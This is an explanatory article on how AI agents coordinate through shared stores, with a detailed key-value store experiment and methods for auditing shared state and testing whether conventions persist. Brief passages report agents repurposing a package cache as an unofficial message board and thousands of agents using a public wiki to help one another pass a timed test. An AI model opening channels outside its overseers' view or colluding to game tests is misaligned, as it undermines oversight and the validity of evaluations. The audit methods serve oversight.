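# Shared memory and stigmergic coordination among AI agents: how conventions persist, how bad entries spread, and how to audit shared state

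## What shared memory and stigmergy are

Shared memory among AI agents is stored material, such as a file, a cache or a database, that more than one agent can read or write. Through it, one agent can affect another without sending it a message, even after the first agent has stopped running. Suppose a coding agent working on a failing test suite finds that the payment tests pass only if the database starts first. It adds a line about this to a notes file in the repository, and its run ends. The next morning, a different agent starts an unrelated task in the same repository, reads the notes file, and starts the database before running any tests.

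An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, and a *session* is one run of an agent, from first prompt to end. The notes file is a *shared store*, which is any place that more than one agent can write to or read from, even if nobody meant it for communication. Each item in a store is an *entry*. The added line is also a *trace*, a change an agent leaves in its environment that can alter what a later agent does.

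### Why nothing survives without a store

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and ordinary use does not change them. Any information the model uses about the current task must be in its context window, the text it receives for a single call. Even within a session, the surrounding program provides the continuity. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which each step is one model call, and the program supplies the instructions and a record of the agent's own previous steps every time. When the session ends, the program stops supplying that record.

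*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes an episodic way of building agents, in which the agent takes a task, reasons, calls tools, answers and resets. It loses the observations it gathered, the tool outputs it trusted and the sub-goals it gave up on. Material can carry over to later sessions in two ways. Developers can train it into the weights, which takes a separate process and affects every later session of the retrained model. Or somebody, often the agent itself, can store it outside the model with a single write, and a later session can load it into the context window.

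### The read-write cycle

An agent writes an entry to a store, which keeps it even if nothing is running in the meantime. Later, an agent retrieves the entry by opening a file, looking up a key or running a search, and the program copies the text into that agent's context. The model then responds to the entry along with the task and the system prompt, and the agent may or may not act on it. If the agent then writes its own entry, that entry is partly based on the older one, and the cycle repeats.

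Abrahamsson and colleagues logged a run on 31 October 2026 that shows the whole cycle in under three minutes. Four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shared a key-value store, a list of named slots with one value in each. Their prompts described the store as a convenience for saving intermediate work and didn't mention other agents. Agent 0 had to report C_A times C_B but had only the number needed to compute C_B, while agent 2 had only the number needed to compute C_A.

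All four agents first listed the store and found it empty. Agent 0 then computed C_B and saved it as 34, and three seconds later agent 2 saved C_A as 39. About half a minute later, both listed the store again and saw each other's keys. Agent 0 read C_A, agent 2 read C_B, and both submitted 1326, the correct product. The store had changed, but their prompts had stayed the same apart from each agent's record of its own steps.

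The writers in this experiment were still running during the reads, but the mechanism doesn't require them to be. In an extension, the researchers put the partner's value into the store beforehand, and all four models they tested retrieved it.

Ding and colleagues split the cycle into more stages: observe, write, validate, organise, retrieve, act, and afterwards update or forget. Validation means checking an entry before later sessions can rely on it. The short version above omits this stage, and researchers seem to neglect it too. Of the 435 works the survey coded, 269 dealt with retrieval, 200 with writing and 87 with validation. These publication counts are only weak evidence of what deployed systems do.

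### Termites, wasps and a general definition

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this kind of influence *stigmergy* in 1959, from the Greek for sting and work, to explain how termites rebuild a nest. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes the puzzle he was working on. A colony looks highly organised, yet each insect seems to act on its own and largely ignore its nestmates. Some scientists treated the colony as a kind of superorganism with its own laws. Others, especially Etienne Rabaud, held that the insects merely worked side by side, each as if alone.

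Grassé attributed the organisation of termites' building work to the nest. A particular configuration of the nest triggers a building action, which changes the configuration, and the new configuration triggers another action by the same termite or any other worker.

Smith's 1978 experiment on a solitary wasp, *Paralastor*, shows how literally an animal can follow such traces. The wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. Once the third stage was complete, Smith made a round hole in the neck of the funnel, equivalent to the stimulus that starts funnel construction. The wasp examined the damage several times, then responded to the misleading trace by competently building a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first.

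Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared medium, without direct messages. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, generalized the definition beyond insects. An agent's work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or by others. *Stigmergy*, his later essay for general readers, explains that a reader of the trace therefore does not need to know who made it or why, and that the maker and reader need never be present at the same time. His favourite human example is Wikipedia, where a reader notices a mistake, corrects it, and leaves a page that prompts the next correction.

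Theraulaz and Bonabeau also distinguish quantitative from qualitative stigmergy. Ant trails are quantitative because more ants follow a stronger scent, and they strengthen it as they go. In qualitative stigmergy, different marks trigger different actions, as the stages of the funnel do. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of how a group of agents coordinated on a third-party wiki, classifies the agents' written marks as qualitative.

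### Two ancestors in computing

Computer scientists built shared stores for coordination decades ago. In a *blackboard system*, several specialist programs work on one problem by reading and extending a common record of the partial solution. *CodeCRDT* (2025), a study of agents that write code together, cites Hearsay-II (Erman et al., 1980) as the standard example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) sketches a version for language-model agents in which every entry has a value, an author, a time and a confidence score. If two agents write to the same key, the store keeps the entry with the higher score.

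Linda, which David Gelernter introduced in 1985, is a more general design. Independent processes place small records called tuples in a common space, and other processes fetch them by describing their content, without addressing the process that wrote them. Gelernter and Nicholas Carriero argued in 1992 that such a space can connect programs that otherwise have no information about one another. Abrahamsson and colleagues call their store a tuple space with authorship, but the authorship appeared only in the researchers' logs. The agents saw keys and values and could not tell who wrote them.

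Linda and blackboard systems both had rules for simultaneous writes. *CodeCRDT* notes that Linda used locking and blackboards used a central ordering of changes, whereas stigmergy is best-effort. Many stores that agents use today are also best-effort. In the run of 31 October, the other two agents, working on unrelated tasks, both saved an answer under the name "eighth_term", and the later write, 77, replaced the earlier one, 52.

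### The stores that agents use

Language-model agents share state through several kinds of store. For an auditor, the most important differences between them are who reads an entry and what makes them read it.

| Store | Who reads it | When | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad: a file or folder for working notes | The agent that wrote it, and any other agent with access to the same workspace | During a task, if the agent looks | Until someone clears the workspace |
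| Key-value store or cache | Any agent that knows the key or can list the keys | When an agent asks for the key | Until an overwrite, a deletion or an expiry time |
| Searchable memory service | Every agent whose searches reach the same index | At the start of a session or before a step, if the search matches | Often indefinitely, including entries that no search returns |
| Skill library: saved procedures | Agents with a task like the one the procedure solved | When an agent looks for a way to do the task | Until someone retires the procedure |
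| Repository and its instruction files | Every agent and person who works on the project | Instruction files often load at the start of each session; other files when a task leads to them | As long as the project; version history keeps earlier text |
| Task queue or issue board | The agents whose role covers the item | At each scheduled or triggered run | Until someone closes the item, and usually afterwards as a record |

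Every session loads an instruction file automatically, so a bad line in it reaches every session. A scratchpad entry reaches only the agents that open it. A memory service falls between the two, because a search procedure picks the entries and the agent may never learn what else was in the index.

Skill libraries differ from other kinds of memory because agents run the entries. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saved working programs and called them again as actions. Ding and colleagues point out that a false fact is only evidence that a model may weigh, while a bad skill takes effect as soon as an agent calls it.

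Task queues most closely resemble Grassé's nest. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a group of coding agents, each launched by a scheduler at most once an hour. Some look for faults and file issues. Others pick up the issues and propose fixes as pull requests, which are changes awaiting approval. Review and merge agents decide which changes to accept, and a manager agent steers the rest through the same issue board. An open issue records one agent's work and prompts another's, much as a half-built pillar does.

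A list of official memory stores will miss some of the places agents use as shared memory. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments turned a software package cache into a message board, though nobody had set it up as a memory.

### How text differs from a pheromone

A scent trail has a place and a strength, while a text entry can contain an instruction and the reason for it. The reason helps a careful reader, who can test it against the facts. One of the agents with an unrelated task read "eighth_term", got 77, noted that the cached value was incorrect, and submitted its own answer, 52, whereas the wasp *Paralastor* inspected the hole and built anyway. But an instruction can also steer a reader on matters unrelated to why the reader opened the store, and the model receives that instruction as text in the same context window as its legitimate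 task.

Text also stays as it is until someone deletes or changes it, whereas pheromones evaporate, so a trail disappears once ants stop reinforcing it. Designers can make stored text fade too. Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared text store that decays, and some older tuple-based software had evaporation rules. Most ordinary files and databases have no such mechanism. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* describes revision history as a wiki's closest counterpart to evaporation, since an edit removes old text from view but keeps a copy.

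The age of a stored text entry is a poor guide to its influence. An entry can fall out of use if searches stop returning it, then regain its full influence when a later search matches it. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months earlier can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

### Crossing, coordination and persistent structure

Accounts of agents with shared stores often run together three findings that need different evidence.

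Information crosses between agents when one agent reads an entry whose current value another agent wrote. This is called a *cross-agent read*, and a log that records authors and reads is enough to show that one happened. A cross-agent read may mean very little. For example, the agent that read 77 and discarded it made a cross-agent read only because two agents had picked the same name for a slot.

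*Coordination* requires more. Malone and Crowston defined it in 1994 as managing dependencies between activities. Agents 0 and 2 coordinated in this sense, because each needed the other's half to reach 1326 and used what the other had saved. Abrahamsson and colleagues follow Heylighen's broader sense, using "coordination" as their short name for any cross-agent read, and measure the stricter kind separately. Neither measure shows that an agent meant to communicate. Agent 0 said it was saving a known intermediate result, which is what an agent working alone would do.

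*Persistent structure* consists of conventions, roles or divisions of labour that outlast the agents that began them. A *convention* is a way of acting that agents follow because others do or did, even though another way would have worked as well. The run of 31 October contains no conventions, only two apparent ones. The names C_A and C_B came from the task text. Two agents both chose "eighth_term", but each had last looked at the store when it was empty, so neither copied the other. They were the same model with similar tasks. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* lists this sort of baseline similarity among the rival explanations for apparent coordination, and it can also explain apparent conventions.

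Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) provide an example closer to persistent structure. They placed initially identical agents without assigned roles in a simulated world, where later agents copied and refined devices that earlier ones had left behind. The software factory's division of labour also persists between sessions, but saved routines recreate the roles at each launch, so this persistence isn't evidence that the agents pass the roles on through the board.

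## Finding shared stores and testing whether agents coordinate through them

An audit of shared state starts with an inventory of every service the agents use, whatever its official purpose. This includes folders, repositories, caches, issue boards, memory services and any website that accepts edits. For each one, the auditor needs to know who can write to it, who can read it, how long entries stay, and whether each entry is labeled with its author.

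### Designed stores

If a store was built as a memory, its documentation covers most of this. Copilot Memory, which lets GitHub's coding agents keep what they learn between sessions, needs two lines in an inventory, one for facts about a repository and one for personal preferences. Agents can create repository facts only in response to actions by contributors with write permission, but anyone with read permission can start a task that uses them (GitHub, 2026). Personal preferences are available only in later interactions with the same user, according to GitHub's documentation page *Copilot Memory*.

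Copilot deletes an entry after 28 days without use, but GitHub says the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry, so an entry in regular use can stay indefinitely. Copilot can also pick up facts from pull requests that a team closed without merging, though it is supposed to check them against the current code before relying on them. Administrators can switch the feature off for a repository, which stops agents from storing or reading its facts. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026), the existing facts remain, so a repository marked "disabled" in an inventory may still hold facts.

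Anthropic's managed agents access a memory store as a folder. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, writes to the folder sync across all sessions that share it, and each write creates a version attributed to the session that made it. People and programs can also edit the store through an API, so agents are not the only possible writers. Access is read-write by default but can be set to read-only, so an auditor should record which setting each session had.

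### Incidental stores

Documentation won't list a shared store that people set up for some other purpose. For example, OpenAI's agents turned a package cache into a message board. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes a small public wiki that thousands of agents used in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test.

An auditor can find shared stores by checking what a session's permissions let it change that another session could notice. To test a possible store, one session saves a harmless, unique phrase, and a second session, running with another agent's permissions, searches for it. If the phrase turns up, the two agents share a store, even if the system diagram doesn't show one. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the write may not have reached the second session yet.

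Incidental stores can also be useful. In *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026), a Thoughtworks executive describes ten engineers who spent four days directing coding agents to build a practice version of an airline's disruption-management system. The agents shared one repository and one specification, and the engineers had told them to keep their plans in the repository, linked to the specification's numbered sections. When the automated builds began to fail, the engineers added a rule that agents must continually commit their work, merge in everyone else's changes, and push the result. The rule was meant to catch build failures early, but it also kept every agent supplied with the others' updated plans.

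One agent was writing an evaluator, which checks whether a proposed recovery plan breaks any constraints. Another was writing the search for such plans, which depends on the evaluator. Each agent's work plan recorded where the two pieces would have to connect. When one agent marked a line as in progress, the other did not work on it, and once the work was finished, the other agent found notes on how it had been done. The engineers noticed this and began to make use of it, for instance by telling an agent to watch the repository for a cost model that somebody else was building and to integrate it when it appeared.

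Later, the frequent pushes overloaded the build system, so the team switched to pushing only coherent chunks of work. The agents could still read and write the same repository, but they no longer got running updates on one another's work. An inventory should therefore also record when a write becomes visible to other agents.

This is one team's observation over a few days, with no comparison group, and Edwards-Alexander doubts he could reliably prompt the behaviour again. He would rather build the channel on purpose and keep it separate from source control. *Agensh* (2026), a system for organising up to 1,024 agents, comes close to that. It has a Git workspace for the work itself, a message interface, and a separate "shared context" for findings and claims of work. When a worker's call to one of the system's tools returns, the system forwards any new entries that other workers have added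 to the shared context, so workers don't have to look for them. In an accidental store, workers do have to look, and whether they do so matters a great deal.

### The Tampere experiment

The Thoughtworks agents had a common specification and a visibly shared repository. Abrahamsson and colleagues, at Tampere University, tested agents that had no such hints. Each run, which they call a world, gives four copies of one model access to a key-value store that starts empty. The prompts describe the store as a convenience and never mention other agents. Each agent has at most 20 steps, and at each step it can list the key names, read a key, write a key or submit its answer.

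Two agents get self-contained problems, and the other two each get half of one computation. In the 31 October run, each half was a digit sum. Agent 0 had the number 861298, which gives C_B, and agent 2 had 659838, which gives C_A. The pair took the following steps.

| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store: empty | Lists the store: empty |
| 1 | Writes C_B = 34 | Writes C_A = 39 |
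| 2 | Lists again: sees C_A | Lists again: sees C_B |
| 3 | Reads C_A: 39 | Reads C_B: 34 |
| 4 | Lists once more | Lists once more |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

The exchange depends on step 2 because both agents had already checked the store and found nothing. An agent that never checked again would have missed its partner's entry.

The two main outcomes were whether any of a world's four agents made a cross-agent read and whether the pair achieved *joint success*, which requires both members to submit the correct joint answer. The researchers ran nine models from three providers, normally in 50 worlds each. A second researcher from the same group then rebuilt the environment from a written protocol, without seeing the original system or its results, and reran the original prompts. The counts below exclude worlds spoiled by technical failures, such as replies the program could not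 parse.

| Model | Cross-agent read, original | Cross-agent read, replication | Joint success, original | Joint success, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | no estimate | 34 of 50 | no estimate |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
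| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Most of the pattern recurred in the replication, which gives no estimate for GPT-5.4 because invalid replies spoiled 49 of its 50 worlds. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of cross-agent reads fell by 28 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 46), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Counts of zero should also have intervals, because 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

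More capable models did not coordinate more. OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5 nano, read another agent's value in 45 of 49 worlds, while Google's Pro model never did. Anthropic's smaller model made such reads routinely and its larger one rarely. Cross-agent reads and correct answers need separate columns because GPT-5 nano pairs got the right answer in only 15 worlds despite reading each other's values so often.

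According to the step logs, most of the differences between models came from whether agents saved intermediate results. Agents ran at least one listing in nearly every world, but the paired agents of Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved an intermediate result in 100 original worlds, and those of Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 9 of 50. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved one in every world. Across both implementations, a read followed in 493 of the 501 worlds where a listing had shown an agent someone else's entry, and no model was notably less likely to read.

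### What each control rules out

Agents might succeed jointly without using the store, for example by guessing or because the task text reveals more than its designers thought. The simplest control removes the store and the paragraph that describes it. With this control, GPT-5 nano's joint success fell from 15 of 49 worlds to 0 of 49, and from 8 of 50 to 0 of 50 in the replication. But removing the store also changes the prompt and leaves the agents with fewer operations, and either change could affect how they work.

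A private store avoids that problem. Each agent gets the same prompt and operations, but reads and writes in a space that no other agent can see. The researchers ran this comparison in an extension whose design they fixed before collecting any data. GPT-6 Astra's joint success fell from 49 of 50 worlds to 0 of 50 in the original system, and from 47 of 50 to 0 of 50 in the rebuilt one. Its paired agents still saved their halves in every world. They also used the store more than when it was shared, repeatedly listing and reading its contents without finding the partner's value. Since only the sharing had changed, this is the study's strongest evidence that the shared store carried the missing halves.

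The third control tests whether the agents failed to find a stored value or no value had been stored. The researchers put each agent's half into the store before the agents started. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never written anything in the original runs, reached joint success in 50 of 50 worlds in both systems. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from almost none to 48 in one system and 50 in the other. So these models can retrieve and use a partner's value, and their low scores came from an empty store. A fleet that mixed them with a model that writes readily might behave very differently, but the study did not test this.

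The last control removed a clause from the end of a sentence in the system prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", which reads like ordinary advice for careful work. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's cross-agent reads fell from 50 of 50 worlds to 1 of 50 in both systems. The agents still listed the store once at the start, when it was empty. With the clause, 99 of 100 paired agents in the original system listed it again after their partner had written. Without it, none did, and fewer saved their own half. An apparent difference in character between models also disappeared. With the clause, GPT-6 Astra had cross-agent reads in 100% of worlds and Claude Sonnet 5 in 4%. Without it, each had them in 2%.

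GPT-5.4 mini showed a smaller drop in the original system, from 33 of 50 worlds to 11. The rebuilt system showed no effect for this model, but it had lost many of the model's worlds to invalid replies.

### Collisions, intent and measurement errors

A cross-agent read can happen by accident when two agents choose the same key, as with "eighth_term", and in some conditions most cross-agent reads happened this way. In the first stage of the replication, before the second researcher received the original prompts, GPT-5 nano made cross-agent reads in 17 of 50 worlds without ever listing the store. Most of these reads used generic keys such as "calc" and "temp". In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent returned to a key it had written itself and got a value that another agent had since written over its own. Counting only reads of keys that the reader had never written reduces the 17 worlds to 2. An auditor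 should use this stricter count, because with the looser one, agents overwriting each other's notes would be counted as coordination.

An agent's use of another agent's value also does not show that either intended to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves just as often when nobody else could see them. The prompts were identical in both conditions, so the agents could not have known the difference, and equal rates are what one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the recorded reasoning of the 381 paired agents that had made a cross-agent read in the original system. Only 21 mentioned another party, such as "another worker", and 20 of those did so before seeing any entry by another agent. None of GPT-6 Astra's 100 readers mentioned another party. The task text named C_A and C_B, so an agent could look up C_A as a missing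 variable without considering who had saved it. Recorded reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but none of this evidence suggests deliberate signalling.

The names also helped the agents find each other's work. Of 615 cross-agent reads in the original system, 396 used a key that the task text had supplied. Real agents often lack such a shared vocabulary, so their rates might be lower.

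Rates did fall when the second researcher wrote new prompts. These told each agent explicitly that its assignment did not include the other value, and described the storage as a place to save values under keys of the agent's choosing. GPT-6 Astra had cross-agent reads in 41 of 50 worlds but joint success in only 13. GPT-5.4 mini fell to zero. The researchers caution that the OpenAI models also ran at a lower reasoning setting than planned, so the wording may not be the whole cause. The setting is a poor explanation for GPT-6 Astra's drop, because the model scored 50 of 50 on both measures at the same setting with the original prompts.

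Some of the other drops came from the format of the replies rather than the agents' choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no valid worlds out of 50 in the reworded runs because it tended to write a sentence or two before the structured command that the program expected. The program rejected those replies, but the original system's more tolerant rule would have accepted 308 of the 309. When the researchers sent GPT-5.4 mini the same 50 requests through an intermediary service, 7 or 8 of the replies contained several commands, which both systems' rules reject. When they sent the requests directly to OpenAI, every reply contained a single command. The rejected replies often began with a write, so the surviving worlds made the model look less inclined to save its work than it was.

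All of this concerns copies of one model doing short arithmetic. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that game-playing programs written independently by language models often use incompatible strategies, and so score worse with one another than with copies of themselves. Their agents knew they had partners, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a mixed group would match the rates above.

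The replication also has a timing problem. The researchers took digital fingerprints of their files to prove that they had fixed decisions and results before comparing them, but most of the original system's data date from 31 October, after its author had seen some early figures from the reworded runs. The extension with the private store and the removed clause followed the proper order, so the two most important comparisons avoid this problem.

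### Running the test on another system

The same design works on a live system's own agents, run in a copy of the system's environment so that test entries cannot reach real work. The second researcher spent only $43.60 on model calls for the extension's 800 worlds.

1. Write a pair of tasks in which each agent can compute only half of what both need, and add a few unrelated tasks so that the store holds other entries as well. Change the numbers in every run and clear the store between runs.
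2. Keep the deployed system prompt, tools and store description exactly as they are. Any hint about other agents would turn this into a test of whether agents can cooperate when asked.
3. Run the pair with the shared store, with private stores behind the same interface, and with the missing halves already in the store. Then repeat the shared condition with any instruction to recheck the workspace removed, or with one added if the prompt has none.
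4. Log the author of every value, and count separately how often paired agents wrote their half, saw an entry by another agent, read a key they had not written themselves, and reached the joint answer.
5. Report every discarded run and the reason. Keep the model version, reasoning setting, parsing rule and request route the same across conditions.

Fifty runs per condition will reveal a large effect. They cannot establish that a rare one is absent.

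| Result | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The pair succeeds with the shared store and fails with private ones | The store carries information between agents | Which other agents can read and write it |
| The pair succeeds even with private stores | The halves travel by another route, or a task gives away too much | The task text, then the inventory, for a store it missed |
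| The pair fails with an empty shared store and succeeds with a filled one | Agents can use what they find, but nobody wrote, or nobody looked after the write | The counts of writes and of later listings |
| The pair fails even with a filled store | Agents do not look, do not recognise the entry or cannot do the task | The logs, including rejected replies; this result cannot clear the store |
| Agents make cross-agent reads but the pair fails | Agents reuse the same key names, or ignore what they read | Whether each reader had written the key before |

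The third result offers only limited reassurance, because failure with an empty store can depend on a single line of the prompt. With the recheck clause, GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in 49 of 50 worlds in the original system and 47 in the rebuilt one. Without it, they succeeded in 1 and 0. Adding such a line for unrelated reasons could open the channel, and so could switching to a model that saves more of its work. If the agents are not supposed to share information, the dependable remedy is to give each its own store. If sharing is intended, Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate namespaces and a log of who wrote what.

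## Testing whether a convention outlasts the sessions that made it

In the Tampere experiment, one agent could pick up a number that another had stored. Showing that agents have passed on a way of working through a store is harder. It requires evidence that agents arriving after the founders have gone keep doing what the founders did, and that they do so because of what the founders left behind.

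Suppose the coding agents in one repository write notes for the next session in a folder called "baton". The name is a convention, since "handoff" would have worked as well. A month later, the original sessions have all ended, but new agents still use the name. They may have picked it up from the folder, but they could also have got it from a line in the system prompt, or the model may tend to pick that name anyway.

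### How newcomers take up a convention

A new agent has to read the shared store before its contents can affect what the agent does. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, studied groups of three language-model agents that shared a text store for 100 cycles and began each cycle with no memory of the one before. Claude and Kimi usually checked their inboxes and listed the store's keys (90.4% and 81.7% of the time), while Gemini read its inbox only 24.8% of the time. The prompt contained little more than an instruction to continue the work. In one logged cycle, Kimi inferred from this instruction that there must have been earlier work and looked for it.

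Newcomers can also use the entries they find as templates. In four of Jones and Hauert's ten runs, the agents wrote most of their entries in fixed types, such as an overview, a reflection and a status report. The next cycle's agents read these entries and wrote their own in the same form.

Newcomers who build on earlier work have a practical reason to keep its form. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes an example from SwarmWorld, Pal, Wang and Buehler's simulated world, in *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo, không cần giao tiếp*. One agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the device's program, raised the threshold to 0.50, and installed the new version on its own device to compare the two.

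Every newcomer that follows a convention leaves one more example of it. Twelve notes in the baton folder look like agreement among twelve agents, even if eleven of them copied the first. Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built this effect into simulated agents that forage on a grid. A trace's strength is multiplied by 0.8 if one agent has marked the spot, 1.3 if two have, and 2.0 if five or more have. The weight is the same whether or not the later agents were following the earlier ones. Language models don't apply such a formula, but a model that reads twelve similar notes can't easily tell copies from independent choices.

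### How long a trace lasts

A simple equation describes how a trace builds up and fades:

s(t+1) = (1 − ρ)s(t) + Δ

Here s(t) is the strength of the trace in round t, ρ is the fraction that disappears each round, and Δ is the amount agents add each round. Khushiyant's grid traces follow a rule of this form. In a text store, s could be the number of readable entries that use the convention.

The trace stops growing when the loss equals the deposit, ρs = Δ, so its steady-state strength is Δ/ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 2, that is 20. Starting from an empty store, the strength passes 10 in round 7 and 18 in round 22, then slowly approaches 20.

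If deposits stop, the trace keeps nine tenths of its strength each round, so it halves in about 6.6 rounds (0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5). A trace that starts at 20 falls below 1 after 29 rounds. The halving time depends only on the decay rate ρ, so heavily used and faint trails fade by the same proportion each round. If newcomers keep depositing at half the founders' rate, the strength settles at 10, so a convention can survive turnover in a weakened form.

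An ordinary file store has ρ = 0, so the equation becomes s(t+1) = s(t) + Δ and has no steady state. Fifty rounds of deposits at 2 a round give a strength of 100, which stays at 100 after the deposits stop. A folder with 100 batons may therefore belong to a convention that nobody has followed for months. To find out whether sessions still follow it, an auditor has to measure Δ, what new sessions write.

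The equation also leaves out whether any agent reads the trace. In Jones and Hauert's runs, the store grew to around 100 keys without Claude in the group and more than 150 with it, but the agents accessed only about eight different keys per cycle. In one run, the agents never reread 43% of what they wrote.

### Replacing the agents and wiping the store

The turnover test separates the agents' contribution to a convention's persistence from the store's. Once the convention is well established, the tester copies the system and runs the copies under four conditions, which combine keeping or replacing the agents with keeping or wiping the store. Keeping the agents means continuing their sessions with their contexts intact. Replacing them means ending every session and starting new ones with the same model, prompts and tools, but no private memory from the old sessions. Wiping the store means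 removing every trace of the convention, including old versions and undelivered messages, while leaving the agents enough of their work to continue.

| | Keep the store | Wipe the store |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the agents** | The undisturbed case. If the convention continues, the agents, the store or both may be carrying it. | If it continues, the agents' contexts or private memories carry it. They may soon write it back into the store. |
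| **Replace the agents** | If it continues here but does not return after a wipe, the store carries it. | If it returns, the model, the prompt or the task produces it without any inheritance. |

Suppose the tester makes 50 copies for each condition. New agents with the old store write batons in 46 copies, and new agents with a wiped store write them in 3. The store accounts for the difference of 43 copies. If the agents with the wiped store had written batons in 44 copies, the store would account for only 2, even though the convention would still appear to persist.

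A convention may also vanish when new agents replace the old ones, even though the store is intact. In that case the new agents did not look in the store, did not understand what they found, or saw no reason to follow it. For example, the original agents may have understood an abbreviation that no entry explains.

The condition with new agents and a wiped store matters because it shows whether a convention would arise again without the stored entries. In Jones and Hauert's runs, almost every group came to name its keys after the current cycle, as in "cycle_47_summary". Someone who watched a single run would see this convention survive dozens of complete turnovers. But each group started with an empty store and arrived at the convention separately, presumably because every prompt stated the cycle number. After a wipe, it would probably come back within a few cycles.

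Another control helps if the model has some preference for the convention. In half of the copies with new agents and the old store, the tester renames the folder and all mentions of it from "baton" to "relay". If newcomers write whichever of the two they find in the store, a preference for one word cannot explain both results.

Changing the model is a separate test. A convention that new sessions of one model pick up may not persist after a switch to another model, because the new model may read the store less often or give less weight to old notes.

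### A norm passed down by people

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) ran an experiment of this kind on people in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*. They asked small groups in a dark room to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but such a light appears to drift in the dark, and people who judged it alone estimated that it moved about 4 inches. The researchers planted confederates who announced estimates of 15 or 16 inches.

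They then replaced the members one at a time and continued after the last confederate had left. The newcomers' estimates stayed above those of the solitary judges for about four or five generations after that, then drifted back to the usual level.

The solitary judges were the equivalent of new agents with a wiped store, because they showed what people report without a tradition to follow. The norm eventually faded, which matters for test design because it would have looked permanent if the researchers had stopped after one or two generations.

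People in this experiment learned the norm from members who were still in the room, whereas agents can learn it from a file after its author has gone. In a store that never decays, the fifth generation reads the same founding note as the first, so the convention may persist even if no generation passes anything to the next. To test for transmission between generations, a tester can delete the founders' entries once the first newcomers have written some of their own. This leaves the *derived entries*, which agents wrote under the influence of earlier ones. If the next generation still follows the convention, the derived entries are enough to sustain it. Repeating the deletion for several generations would show whether the convention fades as the estimates did in the dark room.

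### Conventions held in the agents' own memories

Groups of language-model agents can agree on a convention without a shared store. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025, *Science Advances*) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents chose a name from a list and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent could see only its own recent interactions, but groups of 24 to 200 agents still settled on shared names.

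The groups also converged on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. In the condition with new agents and a wiped store, the new group therefore has to run for as long as the founders did. Asking one fresh agent for its first choice will miss a bias that appears only as agents respond to one another.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) extended this work to agents that could each interact with only three neighbours. In each run, sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash played the game, choosing among ten letters. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The researchers ran every combination of eight network layouts and three memory lengths 18 times, for 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each.

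To check whether the model simply favoured a letter, the researchers gave it 2,000 prompts with no history, and its choices were close to even. In the game itself, an agent's choices mostly followed its partners' recent choices.

Agents with short memories agreed more often. In decentralised networks, where any two agents are only a few links apart, pairs matched in 99.6% of the final rounds with a memory of 2 and in 85.2% with a memory of 10. In centralised networks, which include tightly knit clusters, the rates were 94.2% and 89.1%. Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks, from 419 rounds to 615, but sped it up in centralised ones, from 926 to 190. The centralised groups that settled quickly had no common convention, because different clusters had settled on different letters and kept them.

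In a turnover test, the tester should record which convention each newcomer adopts and which part of the store it read, because a high rate of agreement between neighbours is not enough. Two teams might each pass on their own convention faithfully while an average over the whole system shows no clear convention.

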